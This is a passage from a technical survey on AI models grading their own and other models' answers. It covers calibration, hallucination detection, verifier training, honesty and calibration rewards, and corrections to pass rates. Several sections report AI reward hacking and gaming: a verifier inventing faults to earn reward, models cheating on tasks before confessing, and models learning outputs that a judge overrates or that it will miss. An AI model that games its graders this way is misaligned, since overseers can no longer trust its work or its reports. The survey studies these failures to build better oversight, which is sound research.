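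Calibrating a grader on a mixture of easy and hard problems only hides its miscalibration. With equal numbers of answers from the first two columns, 73% of accepted answers are correct. A confidence of 73% is therefore right on average, but it is 21 points too low for the easy problems and 35 points too high for the hard ones.

A developer could instead group problems by estimated difficulty and calibrate each group separately. Estimating difficulty doesn't require an answer key. Zhou and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem from Qwen2.5 3B and treated more varied answers as a sign of difficulty. Their main trends held with this estimate. The estimate fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer, which makes a hard problem look easy.

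Each group still needs some answers that people have checked. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* examines methods that use a few such answers to correct many model verdicts. It proves that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can more than halve the number of checked answers needed.

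## Detecting false statements in a model's own answers and in others'

A grader that has no checked answer to compare with needs some other sign that a statement is false. Much of the research on such signs concerns hallucinations, which are fluent, plausible statements that are false or that a model's source material doesn't support. A model that is guessing may name a different year each time someone asks the same question, and this inconsistency is a sign of its uncertainty. Errors are harder to detect by self-grading when the model gives the same false answer every time, because that sign is missing.

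Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took a model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more with some randomness. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples match it in meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise. On science and trivia questions, larger models in the Qwen and Llama series made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

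A model can make a stable error even on a question it has the knowledge to answer. *HACK* (2025) reports that 9% to 43% of hallucinations on such questions came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "delusion" for a false answer that a model gives with unusually high confidence and keeps when asked to reconsider.

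### Semantic entropy

The usual way to detect guessing is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. Counting different wordings would exaggerate the variation, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by first grouping the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as judged by a model trained to recognise implication. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the semantic entropy is

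$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Suppose ten answers fall into three meanings, with six, three and one answers. Then

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30, the maximum. Ten identical answers give 0 whether they are right or wrong, so a stable error passes as a certainty.

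Tan and colleagues measured this problem in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using two question sets. They tested how well several methods, including P(True) and probes on the models' internal states, separated correct answers from each type of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
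|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the author's states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model's states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost from the definition of self-consistent errors. These errors don't vary across samples, while correct answers sometimes do, so the AUROC can fall below 0.5. The drop for P(True) is more informative because the model grades a single answer without seeing the other samples. It shows that the errors a model repeats are also harder for it to detect when it grades them individually.

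In *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, also had lower entropy when they were wrong than when they were right, meaning that their wrong answers varied less. Cherif attributes this to the models converging on common misconceptions but phrasing correct answers in various ways.

Reasoning before answering may make the problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off, using questions from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. But reasoning also prevents errors. Ding looked at questions on which GPT-4.1 mini gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and found that this majority answer was wrong on 39% of them without step-by-step reasoning and 28% with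 it. Agreement can therefore become a better sign of correctness overall even as the remaining errors become harder to detect.

### When a second model's answers help

Sampling from another model can reveal a stable error, provided that the other model doesn't share it. Suppose a developer flags an answer whenever a second model answers differently. Let $s$ be the chance that the second model gives the same answer when the author model is right, and $r$ the chance that it does so when the author model is wrong. The AUROC of this flag is

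$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + s - r}{2}.$$

The score depends on how much more often the second model confirms right answers than wrong ones. If it confirms 90% of right answers ($s = 0.9$) and repeats 10% of errors ($r = 0.1$), the score is 0.9. If it repeats 90% of errors instead, the score falls to 0.5, which is chance level.

*SAC3* (2023), an early method of this kind, compared a model's answer with a second model's answers to the same question and to rephrased versions of it. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) asked how much a second model could add. To estimate the best that any method could do using agreement among one model's samples, they trained a neural network to detect hallucinations from the full pattern of that agreement. The best existing methods already came close to this estimate. Adding a second model's samples raised the estimate, in some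 cases even when the second model was weaker.

To save computation, Xue and colleagues consult the second model only if the first model's samples agree moderately. When they agree strongly, the procedure accepts the answer, so it never checks the stable errors. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) found in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that a second opinion is most useful in these cases of strong agreement. Across five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks with long answers, disagreement between models was higher on wrong answers precisely when the answering model's own samples agreed. A developer who can run only some checks with a second model should therefore use part of them on answers that look certain.

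How often models share stable errors depends on the task. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This low overlap doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that models' errors are correlated, because the larger Llama model presumably got many of these questions right, and free-text questions allow more wrong answers than multiple-choice ones.

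Other tests found more overlap. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), one model wrote a four-option question about a concept it had invented and marked one option as correct. Thirteen models from four families chose the marked option 54% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, although no true answer existed. The wording of the options may have given away some of the marked answers. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied code in the programming language Rust and found that 55% of the non-existent modules that models referred to appeared in more than one model's output, compared with 25% of other invented items.

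### The same answers scored by the author and by an outsider

Few studies of hallucinations have both the model that wrote the factual answers and another model assess them. These comparisons measure how well the models tell true answers from false ones, or how often they accept answers, so they don't show whether a model's stated confidence is better calibrated on its own answers than on another model's.

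In one such comparison, Tan and colleagues had other models read right and wrong answers by Qwen2.5 7B, and trained a separate probe on each model's internal states. The wrong answers were all self-consistent errors on science questions.

| Model whose states the probe reads | AUROC alone | AUROC combined with the author's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (the author) | 0.825 | – |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
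| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

Models less than half the author model's size did almost as well as the author, and much larger ones did better. When the author's probe was combined with Qwen2.5 72B, the best combination gave the author's probe no weight. If the author had useful private knowledge of its stable errors, its probe should have contributed something. The two small models were equally good alone, but the Llama model added slightly more to the author's probe, which would be expected if its mistakes were less like the author's. That difference is only 0.01, though, and comes from one author model and one set of questions.

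Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a method that needs no training. A second model reads the author's answer, and the researchers record how surprised it is by each token. Their main measure, cross-model perplexity, is

$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_v(y_t)\right),$$

where $p_v(y_t)$ is the probability that the second model gives to the answer's token $t$, given the question and the tokens before it. If it gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the CMP is $1/\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.02} = 10$. In one of their examples, Llama 3 8B confidently dated the United States' entry into the Second World War to 1942, and Qwen2.5 7B gave that year a low probability. A related measure takes the second model's general uncertainty at each token instead of its surprise at the token that the author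 chose.

The researchers compared these measures with the author's own uncertainty while writing the answer, using small models from five families.

| Questions | Author's uncertainty (AUROC) | Second model's better measure (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.727 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.584 | 0.623 |
| Trivia, with a relevant passage | 0.732 | 0.743 |
| Trivia, without a passage | 0.779 | 0.750 |

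The second model was clearly better only on MMLU, and the model that wrote the answers did better on trivia without a passage. This fits the evidence that a model's private knowledge of its own correctness, where it exists, concerns recalled facts. Using the better of two measures for each set of questions also inflates the second model's results.

The second model was never less accurate than the author, so part of its advantage could come from ability. A larger lead in accuracy made the second model's surprise more informative on trivia with a passage, but not on MMLU. On trivia questions, Mistral 7B as the author and Qwen2.5 7B as the second model were almost equally accurate. For this pair, the second model's surprise had an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.847 for the author's uncertainty. Gorbett and Jana think the two models had similar gaps in their knowledge.

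A second model isn't necessarily a good grader when asked directly, either. With P(True), the second models had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.60. Having them answer the question themselves and checking whether the two answers matched worked much better. On school mathematics, this gave an AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.728 for semantic entropy over ten samples from the model that wrote the original answer. On trivia without a passage, semantic entropy did slightly better, at 0.804 compared with 0.789.

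In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers planted false claims in documents and had GPT, Grok and Gemini models answer questions from those documents. Each model then checked all three models' answers for errors. The table gives F1 scores.

| Grader | GPT's answers | Grok's answers | Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 85.3 | 79.7 | 82.4 |
| Grok | 83.4 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Gemini | 87.8 | 81.4 | 87.9 |

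The average is 84.4 for a model's own answers and 83.4 for the other models' answers. Like Wu's formula, this comparison cancels out overall differences in ability. Models graded their own answers no worse than others' here, but the errors came from the documents. Sharing the author's misconceptions doesn't make it harder for a grader to detect a falsehood that neither of them believed beforehand.

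*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) offers a looser comparison. Models accepted answers at similar rates when judging their own answers immediately after giving them and when acting as outside judges. Seeing the reasoning behind an answer affected their judgments much more, because a plausible chain of reasoning could mislead a judge regardless of who wrote it.

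### Detection without a comparison

Other studies measure only how well models detect false statements. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) mainly tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model. It paraphrased 26,803 factual sentences and then made a false version of each by changing one detail, such as a musician's country. Asked whether each sentence contained misinformation, it detected 21.9% of the false ones when it answered directly and 58.2% when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4 Turbo's results were almost the same, 23.3% and 58.4%.

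Part of this gain came from the model flagging more sentences overall, whether true or false. The reported precision implies that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged about 4% of the true sentences without reasoning and 11% with it. Accuracy still rose from 59.0% to 73.5%, so reasoning also helped it tell true sentences from false ones.

The experiment tests less than the paper's title suggests. The model wrote the false sentences because the researchers told it to, and no other model graded them. To check that the sentences resembled real hallucinations, Kadotani and colleagues hid the altered detail and had the model fill it in. It chose the same false detail 3.17% of the time. That is above the chance rate of 0.775%, but the model would still rarely have made these errors itself, so they may be easier for it to detect than its real hallucinations.

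The same limitation applies to HaluCheck, a benchmark of planted errors that Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*. They had models from several families alter facts in English and Chinese texts, and tested whether 14 models could find the changes. Graders could also answer "uncertain", which counted as half right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 85% on the English texts and GPT-5.4 about 71%, while most others scored between 50% and 70%. Finding the exact words that were wrong was harder. No model scored above 73% on English records of agents' sessions, where the grader had to notice a bad plan or a misread tool result.

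Across the 14 models, those that described Chinese Wikipedia topics more accurately were generally also better at locating planted errors in Chinese texts (correlation 0.83). Qiu and colleagues suggest that both tasks draw on the same factual knowledge. But this result compares different models, so it doesn't show that a knowledgeable model catches its own errors, which tend to concern facts it doesn't know.

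Cherif did use errors that the models made on their own. Four small models each answered 150 questions, giving 600 answers, and rated their confidence in each claim from 1 to 10. Over all the answers, this self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.688, the highest of six methods, compared with 0.638 for agreement between samples. The pooled figure is somewhat inflated, since 93% of the answers were wrong on one set of questions and very few on another, so a method could raise its score by telling the sets apart. On ordinary factual questions alone, self-evaluation scored 0.555. Cherif also tested a separate model as a judge, but it gave nearly every answer the same score and used a different procedure, so the study can't show whether models assess their own answers better than those of other models.

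### Checking against outside evidence

If neither the model that wrote an answer nor a second model knows the truth, the grader needs another source for it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter with Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one out. The model has to name the other.

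When the prompt gave only the two scientists' names, models were wrong on 2.5% to 37.2% of the questions, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Many of these errors were not due to missing knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning was wrong 23.9% of the time, but in 61% of those cases it correctly answered separate questions about the deciding fact. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time.

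Hu and colleagues then tried to detect errors in answers by Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.528, another check based on repeated sampling had 0.580, and the best of three methods that read the model's internal states had 0.657. A fact-checking model that compared the evidence from both scientists' profiles reached 0.987. The researchers point out that the comparison is unequal, because the profiles contain the information that settles the question. The result supports giving graders evidence, but is little help in choosing which model should do the grading.

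Outside a test, someone has to find that evidence. Qiu and colleagues gave five Qwen3 models web search results for the HaluCheck texts. The models became better at detecting, locating and correcting errors, and search generally helped more than letting them reason at length. Weaker models gained most, but even with search they could still do worse than the best models without it, partly because the results were incomplete or irrelevant and weak models used them poorly. A false source can also create errors, as happened in *Eval-Pair Matrix* when models repeated planted claims.

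A model may already have the information needed to detect errors like those in Scientist QA. Hu and colleagues suggest asking it about the relevant facts separately and comparing the replies with its original answer. They haven't tested this method, and it would miss any falsehood the model repeats when asked separately.

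## Training a grader and correcting its scores

Developers can train a model to assess its own work more accurately, or leave the grader as it is and correct its scores afterwards. Either way, they need to compare the grader with something more reliable, such as expert marks or an answer key.

### A prover that grades its own proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write and assess mathematical proofs. DeepSeek first trained a verifier, a model that grades proofs without a reference solution. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier received a higher reward the closer its scores were to the mathematicians' scores.

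Before the researchers trained the prover to assess itself, it tended to call its own proofs correct when it wrote and graded them in the same reply, even if the verifier easily found flaws. It could still use the verifier's comments to improve a proof. The paper gives no error rates for this comparison, and authorship wasn't the only difference, since the verifier had special training in grading and saw the proof in a separate prompt. Lack of ability may not explain the prover's leniency, because DeepSeek's procedure starts each prover from the verifier's weights.

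Shao and colleagues then rewarded the prover for assessing its proofs accurately. If the verifier gives a proof the score $s$ and the prover gives it $s'$, the reward for a reply in the required format is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,m,$$

where $m$ is a mark from 0 to 1 for the quality of the prover's written assessment. With $m = 1$, the rewards are as follows:

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
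|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that correctly reports that its proof failed gets a reward of 0.24 instead of 0. A good proof still earns far more, so the reward doesn't encourage writing bad proofs just to assess them accurately.

The prover maximizes this reward by giving the most likely verdict rather than reporting how sure it is. If a proof has a 70% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, a self-score of 1 earns 0.7 on average for agreement, while a self-score of 0.5 earns only 0.5. Giving the most likely verdict can improve discrimination but doesn't produce calibrated probabilities.

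The mark $m$ also comes from the verifier, which had learned to check written assessments as well as proofs. DeepSeek calls this check meta-verification and first used it to train the verifier. Without it, the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults. DeepSeek therefore trained a separate model, the meta-verifier, on experts' marks to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Including its marks in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. But the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so part of the rise could come from analyses that exploit the meta-verifier's weaknesses.

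As the prover improved, the verifier needed labels for harder proofs. DeepSeek had the verifier analyse each new proof many times, then used meta-verification to check the faults it reported. A proof received the label 1 if no analysis found a genuine fault. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. In quality checks, they agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every analysis misses a fault, the proof still gets the label 1, and the next verifier is trained on that error.

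The trained prover's self-scores did help it choose between proofs. It made 32 attempts at each of a set of problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and revised each attempt up to seven times. By the verifier's scores, the proofs the prover rated highest were much better than its average final proof.

Human experts provided stronger evidence by grading proofs from a larger search, in which the same model wrote 64 candidate proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and revised the best. They judged that the model fully solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, compared with 90 for the best human.

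The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs. This suggests that the model is good at telling its correct proofs from its flawed ones, but these contests include only four problems that it didn't fully solve, too few to estimate how often it accepts a flawed proof. The researchers didn't compare the model's grading of its own proofs with its grading of another model's.

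### A separate reward for honesty

In OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report, after answering, whether it had complied with its instructions. The reward for this report, called a confession, depends only on its honesty and does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task loses no reward by admitting it. When the model misbehaved in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

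DeepSeek's method also doesn't reduce the reward for the work when the model admits a fault, because the verifier scores the proof separately. The more important difference is what the model has to report. A confession mostly concerns the model's conduct, such as whether it took a forbidden shortcut, and the model may already have that information. A prover has to find mistakes it missed while writing the proof. A model can give a wrong answer and still honestly report that it followed every instruction, so rewarding honesty doesn't remove the need for a grader that can detect errors.

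### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model has no reason to state its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give both an answer and a confidence $q$, then subtracted the squared error of the confidence from the reward:

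$$R = y - (q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr].$$

The model's expected score is highest when the probability it states, $q$, equals the true probability $p$ that its answer is right. The expected score is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With $p = 0.7$, its expected score is 0.49 if it states 70% and only 0.40 if it states 100%.

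A model rewarded only for calibration could earn a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Adding a reward for correctness removes this incentive with the squared penalty used here, but not with a logarithmic one. Under the logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and says so can expect a total reward of 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

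Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the necessary passages so that the model often lacked information. For comparison, they trained another copy for correctness only and estimated the reliability of its answers using its stated confidence, a probe on its internal states, and a separate classifier. The classifier was also a copy of Qwen2.5 7B, trained on the correctness-only model's right and wrong answers.

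| Source of the confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Probe on that model's states | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Separate classifier for that model's answers | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Model trained with RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

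RLCR had little effect on accuracy. The RLCR model scored 62.1% on HotpotQA, compared with 63.0% for the model trained only for correctness. The RLCR model's calibration was nearly perfect on the kind of question it had trained on, but its average error on the other datasets was 21 points. Its confidence on those datasets is therefore a poor basis for deciding which answers can skip review.

On the new datasets, the RLCR model separated its own right and wrong answers better than the classifier separated the other model's. Damani and colleagues suggest that the confidence estimate may benefit from the internal states that produced the answer, which would be a form of privileged access. But other differences could also explain the result, because the RLCR model wrote out its reasons for doubt before stating its confidence, and the two graders assessed different models' answers.

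Training on mathematics gave different results. Self-assessment with RLCR and the separate classifier both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier had a higher AUROC (0.78 compared with 0.67). Having the RLCR model first imitate a few hundred examples of uncertainty analysis also raised its AUROC to 0.78, but lowered its accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. These experiments don't show that a trained self-grader is generally better than a separate classifier trained on the model's record.

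The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Predicting an outside judge's scores

Many requests have no single correct answer, so a developer can't check a model's confidence against an answer key. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, instead trained models to predict how GPT-5.4 would score their answers. The judge rated each answer from 0 to 9 on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. The reward gave a weight of 0.7 to the judge's opinion of the answer and 0.3 to the accuracy of the prediction, which they measured as

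$$c = \left(1-\frac{\mathrm{MAE}}{9}\right)^2,$$

where MAE is the average absolute difference between the model's five scores and the judge's. Zhang and colleagues call $c$ calibration, but it measures agreement with the judge. No probabilities are involved.

This training alternated with a second step, in which the model learned to predict the scores the judge actually gave its recent answers. The second step applied only to the part of the reply that contains the scores, to avoid disturbing the answers. Alternating the two steps keeps the predictions up to date as the answers change.

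Before this training, the base version of Qwen3 4B had a $c$ of 0.63 on one test set, or an average error of roughly 1.8 points. Training on 160 examples raised $c$ to 0.73 and lowered the average error to about 1.3 points. A version of RLCR adapted to the same task reached a $c$ of 0.68 with about 5,000 examples.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability to predict the judge is largely present before training. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the improvement after training. The base model did much better than random guessing, but the judge's scores are mostly in the middle of the scale, so a model that always predicted a score near the middle would beat random guessing too.

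The improvement also appeared when other models were the judges. On a set of difficult user requests, agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in the training, rose from 0.43 to 0.56. The model had evidently learned more than how GPT-5.4 grades. But all the judges were language models, and they may share errors. A model could learn to predict that a judge will miss its mistake, and this measure would count that prediction as a success.

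### Recalibrating a grader's confidence

Developers who use another company's model as a grader usually can't retrain it this way. They can still adjust its confidence, and the 14 models that Tian and colleagues tested on JudgeBench needed a lot of adjustment, with ECEs ranging from 12 to 74 points. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, 13 of the 14 had an average confidence between 82% and 95%, while their accuracies ranged from 20% to 77%. In that case, most of the difference in calibration between the models came from differences in accuracy.

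Measuring confidence in other ways didn't improve GPT-4o's calibration. Its ECE was 39 points with stated confidence, 47 when the researchers asked ten times and counted the votes, and 45 when they used the model's internal probabilities. To correct this, they pass several graders' verdicts and written reasons to another model, which makes the final decision. They report that this improves both calibration and accuracy.

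Adjusting the scores can't add information they don't contain. In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026), Woo, Wang and colleagues had 13 models, most of them with 7 to 8 billion parameters, write two solutions to each problem, choose the better one and state their confidence. A panel of three other models provided the reference verdicts. Over 17,420 choices, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 was only 0.005 higher when the model agreed with the panel than when it didn't. In 21 of 52 combinations of model and dataset, average confidence was higher when the model disagreed with the panel. JiuZhang3.0-7B had the lowest ECE, but across datasets it agreed with the panel only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

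Radharapu and colleagues looked for better information in the grader's internal states. They trained a linear probe to predict from these states whether a verdict was right, using the Brier score as the training loss. The grader itself stayed the same. They trained the probes on one collection of comparisons and tested them on two others, with these results for ECE:

| Grader | JudgeBench, stated confidence | JudgeBench, probe | RewardBench, stated confidence | RewardBench, probe |
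|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.119 | 0.038 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.106 |

The probes were better calibrated than stated confidence on the harder benchmark but worse on the easier one, where they were too cautious. Radharapu and colleagues point out that caution is useful when accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm. But the result shows that a correction learned on one set of comparisons can introduce errors on another.

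The CaLLM method directly addresses favouritism towards related models, without access to internal states. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats this favouritism as overconfidence within a group of comparisons. When one of two answers comes from the grader's family, the grader is more confident in that answer than people's preferences justify. CaLLM adjusts the grader's confidence using comparisons labelled by people. It aims for multicalibration, which means small errors in every group and at every level of confidence. The developer doesn't have to list the groups, because the method searches for patterns of error in a numerical representation of the two answers.

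CaLLM reduced the family-related calibration error by a median of about 46% on the four datasets that recorded which models wrote the answers. It also raised the grader's accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points across all five datasets. It corrects overconfidence caused by either a preference for familiar text or a shared misconception, so the developer doesn't have to know which is the cause.

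In the tests, the calibration and evaluation comparisons were separate but came from the same dataset. According to the paper, the method may not protect groups that are absent from the calibration data. A developer who calibrates a grader only on answers by unrelated models therefore cannot assume that its confidence will be well calibrated when it grades its own answers.

### Correcting a pass rate

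For some purposes, such as reporting a benchmark score, a developer only has to know what share of a model's outputs is correct. The share that the grader accepts, or pass rate, is a biased estimate. Let $\theta$ be the true share, let sensitivity be the grader's true positive rate, and let specificity be the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, or 1 minus the false positive rate. Then

$$\text{pass rate} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity}),$$

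and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{pass rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI graders. The developer estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a sample of outputs that people have labelled.

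For example, suppose a model grades its own outputs with a sensitivity of 0.90 and passes 70% of them. Its specificity is 0.85 on other models' outputs but only 0.60 on its own.

| | Using 0.85, from other models' outputs | Using 0.60, from its own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of all outputs that are correct | 73% | 60% |
| Estimated share of accepted outputs that are correct | 94% | 77% |

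The true share of correct outputs is 60%, so the uncorrected pass rate is 10 points too high. Correcting it with the wrong specificity makes the estimate 13 points too high. The developer would also believe that 94% of the accepted outputs were correct when only 77% were, which matters if accepted outputs skip human review.

Such corrections can also distort comparisons between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that their assumptions may not hold equally well for every model. Suppose a rival model is also right 60% of the time. The grader passes 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 60% of the rival's outputs, so the grader's own model appears to lead by 10 points. Correcting both pass rates with a specificity of 0.85 increases this false lead to 13 points.

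### Why the labelled sample must include the grader's own work

Lee and colleagues state that their estimate remains unbiased when the labelled sample and the test outputs come from different distributions. This assumes that only the share of correct answers differs and that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity in both samples, so labels for other models' outputs may not be good enough. Their simulation varied the share of correct answers in the labelled sample from 25% to 75% and kept the grader's error rates fixed.

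Self-grading can break this assumption, because a grader may accept its own errors more often than other models'. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail if, for example, length or style affects the grader differently in the two samples. They suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, then combining the results. The same approach works for authorship if people have labelled some of the grader's own outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also describes a version of its correction for graders whose performance varies between types of output.

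Difficulty can cause equally large errors. In the earlier example of hard problems and a strong author, 30% of the answers were correct. The grader accepted 70% of those and 80% of the wrong ones, so its pass rate was 77%. With the sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.50 from easy problems, the formula gives 60%, twice the true share.

A grader's error rates also depend on its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that the balance of "correct" and "incorrect" labels among the examples in the prompt could inflate the grader's estimate of a model's accuracy. The paper recommends comparing the grader's labels with human labels on each set of outputs it will assess. For a model that grades itself, this means making the comparison on a sample of the model's own outputs, graded with the same setup as in actual use.

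### How many labels are enough?

Even with the right sample, the correction magnifies random error, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. In the example, this is 0.5, so any error in the numerator doubles. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen outputs and the model grades a very large number. By the variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper, the corrected estimate of 60% then has a margin of about 11 points either way. If the developer ignored the grader and counted the correct outputs among the 200, the margin would be about 7 points.

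Lee and colleagues work out when a grader's corrected estimate is more precise than one from human labels alone. If half of the outputs are correct and the grader is equally good at recognising correct and wrong ones, it has to be right about 85% of the time. None of the seven graders they tested on people's preferences from Chatbot Arena met their condition for any share of correct outputs. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

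A simpler correction does better when the labelled sample is drawn at random from the outputs being assessed. The developer takes the average difference between people's verdicts and the grader's, and adds it to the grader's pass rate. In the example, the grader wrongly accepts 16 outputs in 100 and wrongly rejects 6, so the correction is −10 points and the estimate is again 60%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Lee and colleagues' formula is more useful when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled sample and the outputs being assessed, but the grader's error rates are the same on both.

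Specificity is also harder to measure for strong models, because it can only be measured on wrong outputs and they produce few. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, 200 random outputs include about ten errors, and a specificity of 0.60 measured on those ten has a margin of error of about 30 points. Planted errors are easy to produce but may be easier to catch than the model's own, which would make the measured specificity too high. Selecting harder problems produces more genuine errors, but the developer then has to estimate separate rates for easy and hard problems. Further training can also change which errors the model makes, so a new version needs new labels.

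## Oversight schemes in which models grade models

Correcting a grader's scores requires answers that people have checked, but scalable oversight concerns work that people can't reliably check. Researchers have proposed that models supply the missing judgment by scoring the work directly, criticising it for someone else to judge, arguing about it with another model, or supervising a more capable model. A grader's mistakes affect these schemes differently.

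### AI feedback as a training reward

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model grades the outputs of the model being trained, and those grades are used as the reward. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a judge that rejects good work only withholds a reward, while one that accepts flawed work teaches the model that the flaw is acceptable. Training also steers the model towards outputs the judge overrates, a form of reward hacking, so false acceptances that are rare at first can become common.

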